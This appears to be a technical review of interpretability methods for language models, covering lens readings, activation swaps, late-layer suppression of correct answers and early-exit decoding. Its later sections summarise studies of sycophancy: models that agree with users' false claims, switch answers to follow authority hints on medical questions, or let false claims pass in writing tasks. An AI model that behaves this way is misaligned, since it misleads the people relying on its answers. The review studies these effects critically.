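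The J-lens reading of "Spanish" therefore doesn't show that the current task depends on it. Continuation may still depend on the "Spanish" direction at the passage's own positions, which the swap left unchanged. The model could have read the language from those positions and continued in Spanish.

A second experiment used the earlier passages with a fixed line width, which the model had to continue or answer questions about. The researchers replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties at every position. This did not move the line breaks when the model continued a passage, but it did change the model's answers. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 65 instead of 46, and when asked for only the first letter of that number, it answered S instead of F.

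This suggests that the model tracks line length in another form when it only has to break lines. However, the number words were already missing from the readout in that case, so there was little to swap. The Spanish example is better evidence of an unused word, because the word was clearly present there.

### Removing the ten strongest words

Gurnee and colleagues tested which abilities depend on word directions in general by removing the ten strongest at every position across a range of middle layers. They left in place the direction for any word among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would not simply delete the answer. They tested three versions that covered different numbers of layers.

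Performance on several of the fourteen tasks hardly changed even in the most damaged version, including multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, copying an answer from a passage, and judging sentiment or grammar. The damaged Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on other tasks, including trivia questions, analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. Accuracy on two-step questions dropped to near zero.

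The removal reduced the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that written steps store results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its middle layers.

The paper distinguishes between automatic tasks, which survive, and tasks that need flexible reasoning, which don't. The results also fit a simpler distinction, which is whether the task supplies the possible answers. Multiple-choice knowledge questions and trivia questions both test remembered facts, but only the multiple-choice questions include the answer among the options. Some of the damage may therefore affect the model's ability to produce an answer rather than its ability to reason towards it.

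Removing the word directions changed most predictions on ordinary text far less than it changed two-step answers. The predictions that did change often depended on an unstated fact about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's name. Without the directions, the model still wrote a plausible but more generic continuation.

### The same word at two positions

A word can be readable in several places while the model uses only one of them. *MicroLens* tested this on Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers, by editing one position at one layer. Its swap uses unit-length directions for the old word, $\hat d_o$, and the new word, $\hat d_n$. With $m = \hat d_o \cdot h$ for the amount of the old word in the vector, the edited vector is

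$$h' = h - m\,\hat d_o + s\,|m|\,\hat d_n$$

The edit removes the old word and adds $s$ times as much of the new one. The strength $s$ was 4 for questions such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The tests used 25 questions about US cities and 30 about cities elsewhere, all of which the model answers correctly.

In the Dallas question, the J-lens ranks "Texas" among its top five words at the "Dallas" position from layer 6 onwards, although "Dallas" still ranks first. At the last position, "Texas" ranks first at layer 25 and "Austin" ranks first from layer 31. This looks like the redirect case in the invented example, with a late layer reading "Texas" at the last position and writing "Austin".

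The edits point to a different route:

| Where the swap was made | US: new capital ranks first | Elsewhere: new capital ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| City position, best layer | 92% | 98% |
| Last position, best layer | at most 8% | at most 22% |

At the city position, swapping the state or country worked about as often as copying the whole vector from a question about another city. It worked better than swapping the city's name, which succeeded 65 per cent of the time for US cities and 85 per cent for cities elsewhere. The model therefore seems to find the capital mainly from the state or country stored at the city's position. The "Texas" that later leads at the last position contributes little.

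The low figures for the last position may understate the swap's effect. On the Dallas question, swapping there made the model answer "California". Because the test counted only the top-ranked answer, it could have missed a smaller rise in "Sacramento". The margin of "Sacramento" over "Austin" would show whether the swap affected the choice of capital.

For cities outside the US, swapping the country at the city position redirected almost every answer, which suggests that the model used the country to find the capital. The order in which the words appeared would have been misleading by itself. In 77 per cent of these questions, the J-lens showed the capital at the last position no later than the country, as it might if the model had memorised a capital for each city.

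#### The handoff

*MicroLens* copied one whole vector at a time from the question about Oakland into the question about Dallas to find where in the network the position that affects the answer changes. Copying the vector at the city position changed the answer only up to layer 24, and copying the vector at the last position changed it only from layer 25 onward.

By layer 25, then, attention has moved the information that decides the answer from the city position to the last position, a step *MicroLens* calls the handoff. Editing the city position after that is too late to change the answer, even though "Texas" is still readable there and becomes the top-ranked token only at layer 28.

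The layer where the handoff happens depends on the task. In simpler prompts that give a country and ask for its capital, replacing the vector at "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan changed the answer to "Tokyo" when the swap was made at layers up to 21. From layer 22 on, the answer stayed "Moscow".

Copying whole vectors doesn't show what information attention moves to the last position. The capital may already be available at the city position, or an attention head may read "Texas" there and write something closer to the capital at the last position. Either would explain why changing "Texas" after attention has moved the information has so little effect on the answer.

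### Directions that set the output and directions that later tokens read

For a word $w$, the logit lens uses the unembedding vector $u_w$ as its direction, while the J-lens uses $J_\ell^\top u_w$, which also reflects the average effect of later layers.

*MicroLens* compared the two on prompts that list countries with their capitals and end with France. There are two ways to make the model answer "Tokyo". The first is to push the last position towards "Tokyo", in proportion to the length of its vector:

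$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert\,\hat d_w$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the logit-lens direction put the chosen capital first for at least 90 per cent of prompts from layer 7 onwards, while the J-lens direction did so only from layer 28.

The second way is to swap "France" for "Japan" at the position of "France" and let the model find the capital. At layer 20, this worked in 73 per cent of cases with the J-lens directions and 2 per cent with the logit-lens directions. On questions about which company makes a product, it worked in 45 and 16 per cent of cases respectively.

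The difference comes from direct and indirect effects. A push along $u_w$ at the last position can act directly, by staying in the residual stream until it reaches the unembedding. At layer 8, the J-lens direction for a word has an average cosine of only 0.06 with $u_w$, so a J-lens push of the same length adds about 6 per cent as much along $u_w$. By layer 33 the cosine is 0.79, and the two pushes have nearly the same effect.

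A write at the position of "France" can affect the answer only indirectly, and the J-lens includes average indirect effects. A direction that sets the output well can therefore be poor at changing what the model works with, and the reverse can also be true.

### Second steps that start too late

Some wrong answers may arise because a model finds the intermediate fact too late to use it. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the first step gives John Lennon and the second gives Yoko Ono. They tested six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. Among the questions a model got wrong, they kept only those where it could answer each step separately.

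Copying a middle-layer vector into another prompt that leads the model to describe the vector's contents can show where the first step, from "Imagine" to John Lennon, happens. John Lennon typically became readable at "Imagine" in the early layers, and Yoko Ono at the last position in later ones. The first step often finished later when the model got the full question wrong. In Llama 3 8B, it finished at layer 8.9 on average for correct answers and 11.9 for wrong ones.

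Biran and colleagues suggest that the later layers may lack the facts needed for the second step, even if earlier layers have them. Their test, back-patching, gives the model a second chance to use the earlier layers:

1. Run the question and save the vector at one position after a late layer.
2. Run the same question again and insert that vector at the same position after an earlier layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run and read the new answer.

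Back-patching corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the wrong answers with at least one pair of layers, depending on the model and position. In the Llama models, it worked slightly more often at the last position than at the end of the first step (47 versus 39 per cent in Llama 3 8B).

The result shows that many of these models hold enough information to find the answer if they had more layers to process it. But a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs of layers, and success with any one pair counted, so repeated attempts may account for part of the success rate. Back-patching also isn't a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

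Biran and colleagues also differ from *MicroLens* on where the second step happens. In their account, the name "John Lennon" moves to the last position, where later layers use it to find the spouse. They often found the intermediate name at the last position, and blocking attention from "Imagine" to that position could change the answer. These findings show that information moves, but not that the model uses the name once it is there. The swaps in Gemma tested this directly and showed little use of the name, although the larger Llama models may work differently.

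### Edits that later layers undo

An edit can take effect at first and still fail to change the final answer, because later layers restore the original one. This is easy to observe in looped models. Wang and Reid studied one called Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. Each prompt contained a question about a given concept, such as a country or an animal.

Swapping the concept during the last three passes redirected 38 per cent of answers, compared with 21 per cent when it was swapped only during the second pass. In the trials that failed, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of the second pass, then fell to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place. The later passes apparently recomputed the original answer from the unedited parts of the text. This resembles self-repair, in which later layers make up for a missing component,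 but here they replace a specific wrong answer.

Making the swap only during the last pass redirected 25 per cent of answers. No later pass could undo that edit, but the original answer already ranked first when the pass began. In the failed trials, the swap raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. Early edits can therefore fail because later passes undo them, and late edits can fail because the original answer is already well supported.

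The model also recovered when Wang and Reid removed one concept's direction during the second pass, and all 42 previously correct answers stayed correct. When they removed the ten directions that best described each vector, only 6 stayed correct. A researcher who had removed only one direction might have concluded that the second pass didn't matter.

Huginn, another looped model, runs a block of four layers 16 times. Swaps redirected only 13 per cent of its answers to the same prompts and 6 per cent of its two-step answers. But without any edit, Huginn correctly answers only 44 per cent of the first group and 28 per cent of the two-step prompts, so gaps in its knowledge account for many of the failed swaps.

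### What a failed swap can mean

A swap can fail even when the model uses the information at the edited position. The most direct evidence comes from Gemma. On prompts that ask for a word's opposite or its French translation, *MicroLens* succeeded with at most 7 per cent of swaps, whichever lens supplied the word directions. Copying the new word's whole vector succeeded in 80 to 88 per cent of cases, so the model was using information at that position that the word directions did not capture.

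Low J-lens rankings were a warning sign in these cases. At layer 4, the lens ranked such words only about 200th at their own positions, whereas it ranked country names first or second. Words with many meanings ranked lowest, probably because the lens averages over many contexts. "Comfortable" first entered the top five at layer 23, after the handoff, so a swap could not work at any layer. Swapping "undue" for "rural" changed the answer to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20.

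A swap can also fail because the source word is only weakly present. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words across sixteen kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The same swap from France to China could change all three answers. Of 192 swaps, 76 succeeded, most often for countries and least often for number words. Failures were concentrated where the residual stream had little of the source word's direction. The swap formula predicts this, because the edit is small when the amounts of the source and target words' directions differ only slightly.

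Doubling the strength of the edit raised the number of successes to 101, but a stronger edit is not always better. According to Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a web tool for reading and editing models, it is easy to edit smaller models too strongly, and they often need swaps in fewer layers. Nanda adds that errors in a word direction matter more for editing than for reading. Removing an imprecise direction leaves part of the concept behind, and increasing the strength to compensate also increases the error.

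If swapping one word's direction for another's doesn't change the answer, copying the whole vector from a matched prompt helps show why. If the copy does change the answer, the swap probably used the wrong direction or strength. If the copy doesn't change it either, the model may not use that position at that layer, or it may have another copy of the original information elsewhere or recover it later.

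## Correct answers that lead in the middle layers and lose at the end

When a model gives a wrong answer, its middle layers sometimes rank the right one first. Later layers may have suppressed an answer the model knew, which is what researchers often conclude. Alternatively, the model may have encoded the answer without ever favouring it, or later layers may have removed the information altogether. Many published measurements can't distinguish these cases.

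### Wrong examples in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) described this pattern in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models classification prompts that began with several worked examples, labeled correctly in one version and incorrectly in the other. They then decoded a prediction from every layer. The two versions produced similar predictions in the early layers but diverged sharply at what they called the critical layer, after which accuracy with incorrect labels kept falling. With those labels, a prediction decoded from a middle layer was therefore right more often than the model's final output.

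They attributed part of the fall to late attention heads that attend to the earlier examples and copy their false labels. Removing these heads reduced the fall. In this report's terms, these heads redirect the prediction, because they promote the wrong label and don't have to lower the right one's score.

This comparison is informative because it measures accuracy over all questions, including those where late layers correct an earlier mistake. But the wrong label fits the pattern of the examples in the prompt, so the late layers may simply be continuing that pattern, which training rewards. Accuracy can also fall for a more trivial reason. In the family stories described earlier, Phi-4-Reasoning lost many right answers near the end partly because it ranked a blank line above them.

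### Three explanations for a lost answer

The three explanations predict different results for a lens and for a probe trained to recover the right answer:

| What happened to the right answer | Lens in the middle layers | Probe in the late layers |
|---|---|---|
| The model preferred it, then later layers suppressed it | Ranks it first, then lower | May still recover it |
| The model encoded it but never preferred it | Never ranks it first | Recovers it |
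| Later layers erased it | May rank it first, then lower | Fails, even if trained on those layers |

"Erasure" in the last row means that the information itself is gone, which is a stricter requirement than in the earlier sections, where it meant cancelling whatever supported a token's lead.

### Answers that ranked first at some layer

In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) studied questions where a supplied passage contradicts what the model learned in training. They used the logit lens to track the rank of the right answer through the layers for 500 such questions that the model got wrong. The right answer ranked first at some layer in 282 of them (56 per cent). It lost its lead in the middle of the network in 154 of these cases and only at the last layer in the other 128. On a question about the number of episodes in a television series, "111" led in the middle layers, but the model answered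 "5".

The 56 per cent is hard to interpret by itself because it takes the best of many layers. Suppose that ten tokens are plausible answers and that the lens gives eight independent readings, each with one of the ten in the lead at random. The chance that a particular token leads at least once is

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$$

This shows only that a count of this size needs a baseline. It does not estimate the true chance level, because real readings are neither random nor independent.

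One could compare the right answer with a wrong token of the same kind, such as another number from the passage. If the wrong token also led at some layer in about half of the errors, the right answer's temporary lead would be weak evidence that the model had identified it as the answer. This is plausible because attention heads copy many words from a passage, not only the ones that answer the question.

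Late layers also replace wrong leading answers with right ones, so measuring their overall effect requires including questions that the model answers correctly. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. At layer 20, the right answer leads on 90 of the 300 questions the model gets wrong, but a wrong answer leads on 250 of the 700 it gets right. Stopping at layer 20 would therefore lower accuracy from 70 to 54 per cent, but a count restricted to errors would show only the 90 right answers lost in later layers. Decoding methods that stop early or contrast layers have to deal with the same trade-off.

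*Darkness Visible* gives a rough idea of how much later layers help and hurt on ordinary text. In its 12-layer model, the correct token had led at an earlier layer in about 13 per cent of the cases where the final prediction was wrong. But always reading the prediction from the seventh layer instead of the last would have roughly halved the model's accuracy. The study used a tuned lens on a small model, so its 13 per cent is not directly comparable with the 56 per cent.

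#### What the correction achieves

Ma and colleagues attribute these errors to MLPs that overwrite information from the passage with memorised facts, and they built a correction on this idea. The correction first picks a token to support, without knowing the right answer. It runs the model with and without the question and passage, and compares the logit-lens readings of the last ten layers. It favours tokens whose probability rises most with the full prompt and that the last layer attends to in the passage.

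The correction then checks each MLP write $F_k$. If the write lowers the chosen token $a$, so that $F_k \cdot u_a < 0$, the correction removes the part of the write along that token's unembedding direction:

$$F_k' = F_k - \frac{F_k \cdot u_a}{\lVert u_a \rVert^2}\,u_a$$

This raised the share of exactly correct answers in all four models. NQ-Swap, a variant of the Natural Questions test set, replaces the answer in each passage with a different one, so a model has to follow the passage instead of its memory:

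| Model | Natural Questions | NQ-Swap | Average of six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 80.2 | 66.9 → 73.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.7 → 71.2 | 60.7 → 79.3 | 63.1 → 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.3 → 56.3 | 44.5 → 70.4 | 47.3 → 59.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 44.2 → 49.0 | 49.3 → 76.5 | 40.1 → 53.5 |

The gains show that the method is useful, but they are weaker evidence that MLPs had suppressed the right answers. Removing only negative contributions always raises the chosen token's direct score, whatever caused the original mistake. The method also chooses its token by the effect of the passage rather than by whether the token led in a middle layer. On NQ-Swap, an older method that changes only the final output scored slightly higher with Llama-3-8B, at 80.1 per cent.

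A practical method cannot necessarily recover an answer that ranked first in a middle layer. Qwen2.5-7B got 30.5 per cent of the Natural Questions wrong. If the correct answer had been recoverable in 56 per cent of those errors, accuracy could have risen by about 17 points, but it rose by 3. This comparison is rough because the 500 cases came from a different selection of questions.

### A widening gap between two answers

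Models also seem to have information about letter counts that doesn't appear in their answers. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models scored close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B answered 1 almost every time, while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers roughly evenly over the three.

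Linear probes did much better. At the last token of the word, they recovered the count for words outside their training data with more than 80 per cent accuracy at most layers. At the last position of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, their accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80 per cent. Each probe was specific to one letter, so its accuracy did not depend on identifying the letter in the question. The probes therefore show that the model has information about spelling, but not that it has counted the letter in the question.

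To see where the answer goes wrong, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers and measured a probability gap:

$$\Delta_p = p_{\text{given}} - p_{\text{right}}$$

In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap widened by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last MLP, 9 at the last attention block and 8 at the last MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late change came from the last MLP, which widened the gap by about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that these blocks suppress the correct count.

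The gap alone can't establish that the right count ever led. All the selected answers were wrong, so the wrong digit had to be ahead at the output. If both digits have almost no probability in the early layers, the gap starts near zero and has to widen somewhere, whether or not the right count led along the way. Datta and colleagues don't report how often it did.

The gap can also widen when the right answer's logit doesn't change, just as "Texas" lost probability in the invented example when only the logit of "Austin" rose.

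Something similar may have happened in Qwen. Datta and colleagues also report that the last layer raised the probability of the default answer by about 30 per cent. If this means 30 percentage points, the right answer must also have gained about 13 points, because the gap between the two answers widened by only 17 in that layer. But the figures may differ for another reason, such as different averaging.

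Activation patching gives the suppression account some support. In Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers copied the output of one late attention head from a prompt into a version with a different word or letter. This moved the model away from the original prompt's right answer by 10 to 15 per cent of the difference between the two runs. But they used only prompts where the model had favoured the right answer. The head therefore also suppresses right answers that win, like the suppression heads in GPT-2 Small, so its effect doesn't explain why other right answers lose.

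### Agreeing with a false claim

Models often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. Pandey (2026) asked in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* whether such models favour the right reply before they agree. In the prompts, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?"

Pandey used the logit lens to measure the margin between the two possible replies at each layer. The next step was to average this margin over trials where the model correctly disagreed, average it again over trials where it agreed with a false claim, and subtract the second average from the first:

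| Model | Largest difference | Difference at the output | Excess of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.1, at layer 19 of 26 | 8.9 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6, at layer 30 of 32 | 3.5 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.9, at the last layer | 1.9 | 0% |

Pandey interprets the peaks in the two smaller models as a sign that they first detect the error and then override it. Under this interpretation, Llama-3.1-70B would spread the override over many layers instead of showing it as a single event.

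But the measure compares two groups of trials and doesn't track which reply leads within each group. Suppose the margin in favour of disagreeing is +10 in one group and −10 in the other at a middle layer, then +4 and −4 at the end. The difference falls from 20 to 8, much as in Gemma, although the leading reply never changes in either group. Late layers could produce this result just by reducing the model's confidence.

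In a real override, the difference between the groups might instead be largest at the output. For example, if both groups favoured disagreement by 10 in the middle layers and one then switched to −10, the difference would grow from 0 to 20. Llama-3.1-70B, the model that supposedly lacks a distinct override, is closer to this pattern.

As a control, Pandey randomly reassigned trials to the two groups 1,000 times. The observed difference exceeded 95 per cent of the shuffled results at 56 per cent of the layers in Gemma, 76 per cent in Mistral and 31 per cent in Llama. This confirms that the groups differ, but testing whether the model's preference reversed would require plotting each group's own margin.

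Removal experiments provide better evidence that some models detect the error. Pandey identified 13 attention heads in Gemma-2-2B that respond strongly both to a user's false claim and to a false statement on its own. Setting their outputs to zero raised the rate of agreement with false claims from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy at judging isolated statements hardly changed (69 versus 70 per cent). These heads help the model reject a user's false claims, so the model uses information about the error. Removing the corresponding heads from Qwen3-8B had the opposite effect, lowering agreement by 61 points.

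### When the leading answer should lose

Some prompts forbid the word that the model would otherwise give, so a different token should take the lead in the later layers. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word. The model broke this rule in 5 per cent of samples when its probability of giving the word without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44 per cent when that probability was at least 0.8.

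The logit lens gave the forbidden word almost no probability through layer 21 of this model, whose 28 layers Rana numbers from 0 to 27. Successes and failures separated only in layers 22 to 27. The word's probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell in successes, but kept rising in failures. For words with a strong initial pull, the instruction lowered the final probability from 0.93 to 0.22 in successes and from 0.94 to 0.86 in failures.

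In the successful cases, the token that led in the middle layers lost because the model followed the instruction. Counting only errors leaves these cases out and makes late layers seem more harmful than they are.

Rana also measured what each block added to the forbidden word's logit. For words with a strong pull, when the model avoided the word, the last layer's MLP added 9.7 and its attention subtracted 1.2, for a net gain of 8.5. When the model failed to avoid the word, the net gain was about 11.6. The last layer therefore raised the word's logit in both cases, and the word's probability could fall only because other tokens gained more. "Suppression" here at least partly means that other tokens overtook the word. The gap between the forbidden word's logit and the winning word's logit would show this directly.

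#### Where the instruction takes effect

To locate the instruction's effect, Rana replaced the last position's vector at one layer with the vector from the run without the instruction. The rest of the network then ran normally and could still read the instruction from earlier positions. In successes, this raised the forbidden word's probability by these amounts:

| Layers replaced, one at a time | Increase in probability |
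|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 0.01 |
| 18–19 | 0.01–0.03 |
| 20–23 | 0.01–0.06 |
| 24–25 | 0.02–0.07 |
| 26–27 | 0.24–0.38 |

Replacing the vector after the last layer reproduces the output of the run without the instruction, so the 0.38 found there is only the difference between the two runs. At layer 25, the inserted vector was also free of the instruction's influence, yet the probability rose by at most 0.07. The last two layers must therefore have applied most of the suppression again, which fits the peak at about layer 25.

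In failures, the same replacement lowered the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.15, so the instruction had made the word more likely for some of these prompts. The instruction had this effect in 27 per cent of all failures and 13 per cent of successes.

In 90 per cent of failures, the model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "Do not". The same was true of 93 per cent of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures.

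### Encoded but never preferred

A probe can recover an answer that no layer's lens reading favours. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found this in questions about cause and effect whose premises contradict common sense, such as a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They tested eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 80 such questions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
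| Linear probe at its best layer | at least 0.969 |
| Logit lens at the same depth | 0.500–0.583 |
| The model's own yes-or-no answer | 0.350–0.525 |

The readings at that depth fit better with information in a form that the unembedding doesn't translate into "Yes" or "No", so they don't show that the model preferred the right answer and then lost it.

Picking a favourable layer doesn't explain the probe's success. Ding and Zhang chose the layer using other questions, whose premises agree with common sense, and accuracy was still above 0.919 at two layers fixed in advance. Probes trained on shuffled labels did much worse. However, they acknowledge that a question's format partly gave away its label in this test. When they reworded the questions, newly trained probes still worked, but a probe trained on one wording averaged only 0.67 on the others.

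The models could express much of this information when the question took another form. With the rest of the prompt unchanged, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.263 on the ordinary yes-or-no question and 0.988 when it had to choose between two lettered options that showed the direction of the effect. The probe is therefore unlikely to have supplied reasoning that the model couldn't do itself.

In one late layer of Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction behind this signal reduced the difference between the model's outputs for a question and its reversed version by 96 per cent, while removing a random direction had no clear effect. But shifting the vector along the signal's direction changed accuracy on the yes-or-no questions by at most 0.025. The model's output thus depends on the direction, but moving along it isn't enough to set the answer.

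Copying the whole vector from a matched common-sense question corrected 57 per cent of 42 wrong answers. Each question had only two possible answers, so an edit that made the model guess at random would also correct about half of them. Vectors from random donors corrected a smaller share, so the content of the copied vector had some influence.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims, presented either alone or inside a routine writing task. Of the claims that a model corrected when they stood alone, it went along with 19 to 90 per cent inside a task. Qwen3.5-9B gave the words of a claim about the same probability in both settings, and their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model registers the error either way. But the words were identical, so we would expect their vectors to be similar,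 and the similarity doesn't show that a correction ever led as the next token.

### Erased, or replaced at one position

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, make the strongest claim, which is that late layers remove the right answer from the model altogether on multiple-choice medical questions. After the four options, they added a hint that a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician favoured a particular wrong answer.

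The physician's hint reduced accuracy from roughly 60 per cent to 15 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, 29 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 34 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. The effect shrank as the person became less senior. On questions where the hint changed a right answer, the logit lens showed that the hinted letter overtook the right one and stayed ahead from layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. In Gemma, the right letter's probability collapsed as the hinted letter's rose.

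They then trained probes only on runs without hints to recover the right letter at the last position, and applied them to runs with the physician's hint. On questions where the hint changed Gemma's answer, probe accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 after the crossover. The probes kept working on questions where the model kept its answer despite the hint. Linear and nonlinear probes gave the same result, and the researchers conclude that the hint erases the right answer.

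An accuracy of 0.05 is too low to be explained by erasure alone. With four options, a probe with no information would be right about 25 per cent of the time. A much lower score means that the probe usually picks another letter, which Joswin and colleagues take to be the hinted one. The vector therefore contains a wrong answer in the directions the probe reads.

The probes may have learned to read the letter the model is about to give rather than the correct letter. The two letters are the same whenever the model answers correctly, either without a hint or by resisting one, and they differ whenever a hint changes its answer. In that case, all three results would follow even if the correct answer were still present in other directions. Training new probes on runs with hints would test this, as would checking the original probes on questions the model gets wrong without a hint.

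The order of the prompt also limits what the hint could erase. These models pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and the hint comes after the question and its options, so the vectors at those earlier positions are identical with and without the hint. The hint can replace the right answer at the last position, but later layers can still read any information about that answer in the earlier vectors.

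One of the paper's examples suggests that some relevant knowledge does survive. When Gemma wrote out its reasoning about a patient with diabetes, it described the right pattern of test results despite the misleading hint, but then chose an option that contradicted this description.

A further experiment supports a replacement at the last position. Joswin and colleagues took the difference between the vectors with and without the physician's hint and added it to the vector without the hint:

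$$h_{\text{no hint}} + (h_{\text{hint}} - h_{\text{no hint}}) = h_{\text{hint}}$$

Adding the difference between the hinted and unhinted vectors for the same question and layer amounts to copying the hinted vector into the run without a hint. This changed 63 to 82 per cent of answers to the hinted letter. The last position therefore usually contains enough information by the crossover layer to produce the wrong answer. Adding the average difference over many questions changed at most 7 per cent of answers, so the effect depends on the particular question and hint.

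### Which comparisons the studies include

The studies that follow an answer through the layers differ in whether they look at successes as well as errors, and in whether they separate a falling answer from a rising rival:

| Study | Compared with successful cases | Separates the answer from its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, conflicting passages | No | No, follows only the right answer's rank |
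| Datta and colleagues, letter counting | Not in the lens readings | No, reports the gap |
| Pandey, false claims | Yes | No, reports a difference between groups |
| Rana, forbidden words | Yes | Partly, measures the forbidden word's own logit |
| Joswin and colleagues, misleading hints | Yes, with probes | Yes, plots both probabilities |

None of the five papers counts how often a comparable wrong answer led at some layer and then lost. This count would require no new model runs, because the lens already scores every token at every layer.

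## Stopping early or contrasting layers during text generation

Some methods of generating text use middle-layer readings to choose the next token. Early exit outputs the token that leads in a middle layer and skips the remaining layers to save time. DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) instead favours tokens whose probability rises in the later layers. Both methods choose every token without knowing the right answer, so using them tests how often an early leader survives both when the model is right and when it is wrong.

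### A rule for stopping

The simplest early-exit rule calculates next-token probabilities $q_\ell$ after each layer and stops at the first layer where the top token reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\max_v q_\ell(v) \ge \tau$$

Schuster and colleagues used confidence scores of this kind in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM) in 2022. Other rules end the computation once the same token has led for several layers in a row.

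With invented numbers for the Dallas prompt, a 32-layer model and a threshold of 0.85, the rule works like this:

| Layer | Logits (Texas, Austin, Houston) | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3, 2, 1 | Texas, 0.67 | Continue |
| 24 | 5, 2, 1 | Texas, 0.94 | Stop and output "Texas" |
| 32, if the model had continued | 5, 8, 1 | Austin, 0.95 | Output "Austin" |

The rule uses only the vector at layer 24, and later layers would have added 6 to Austin's score. Requiring the same leader at three layers in a row would not help if Texas also led at layers 22 and 23. A threshold of 0.95 would prevent this mistake, but it would also delay the exit for many tokens that later layers would not have changed.

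Such mistakes also occur in real models. In *SpecBound*, Wen and Feng (2026) followed a model as it wrote a blog post about Hawaii. Early layers were often confident in the wrong token, while the right one, such as "tropical", emerged only in deep layers. To correct for this, they divide the logits by a number that is largest in the first layers and falls to 1 at the last. This lowers early confidence, which delays some exits, but it doesn't change which token leads.

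### Agreement in unmodified models

In recent models without extra training, the leading token rarely matches the final one until close to the last layer. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks*, read the leading token after each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers on 5,000 prompts that asked for a yes or no, a choice or a score. It matched the final token on 1.4 per cent of prompts at layer 24, 32 per cent at layer 32 and 78 per cent at layer 35.

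On a separate test of 231 questions, stopping at layer 23 cut the average time from 329 to 210 milliseconds, but accuracy fell from 71 to 37 per cent. The vector at that layer contained more information than the readout showed. When the researchers passed it through a trained map into the last 13 layers of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy was 64.5 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the small model alone.

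Their best method chose at each layer whether to continue, stop or switch to the small model. It reduced the time taken by 15 per cent with no loss of accuracy. However, it stopped early on only 12 questions and switched models on the other 219, so the result is weak evidence about how well early exit works.

Factual answers also settle late. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) selected answers that models gave with a confidence of at least 0.95. In Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the top token took the lead permanently 85 to 98 per cent of the way through the network on average. Wrong answers settled at nearly the same depth as right ones, so the layer where an answer settles is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

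Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, estimated how much early exit could save under favourable conditions. Their test stopped at a layer only if its logits were similar enough to the final ones, which a practical method couldn't know in advance. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while costing at most about five percentage points of accuracy:

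| Model | Layers skipped, multiple-choice knowledge | Layers skipped, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.3% | 4.5% |

They conclude that newer models have less room for early exit, but GPT-OSS-20B, a recent model, has the highest figures in the table. These figures are also not a strict upper limit, because the test compares scores across the whole vocabulary and can continue after the top token has settled.

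### Training changes when a token settles

Ordinary training scores only the last layer's prediction, so it does not directly train middle layers to make the answer readable. *LayerSkip* (2024) randomly drops layers during training, later ones more often, and penalizes poor predictions from earlier layers. This makes early readings more accurate, but they no longer show where the token would have settled in an ordinary model.

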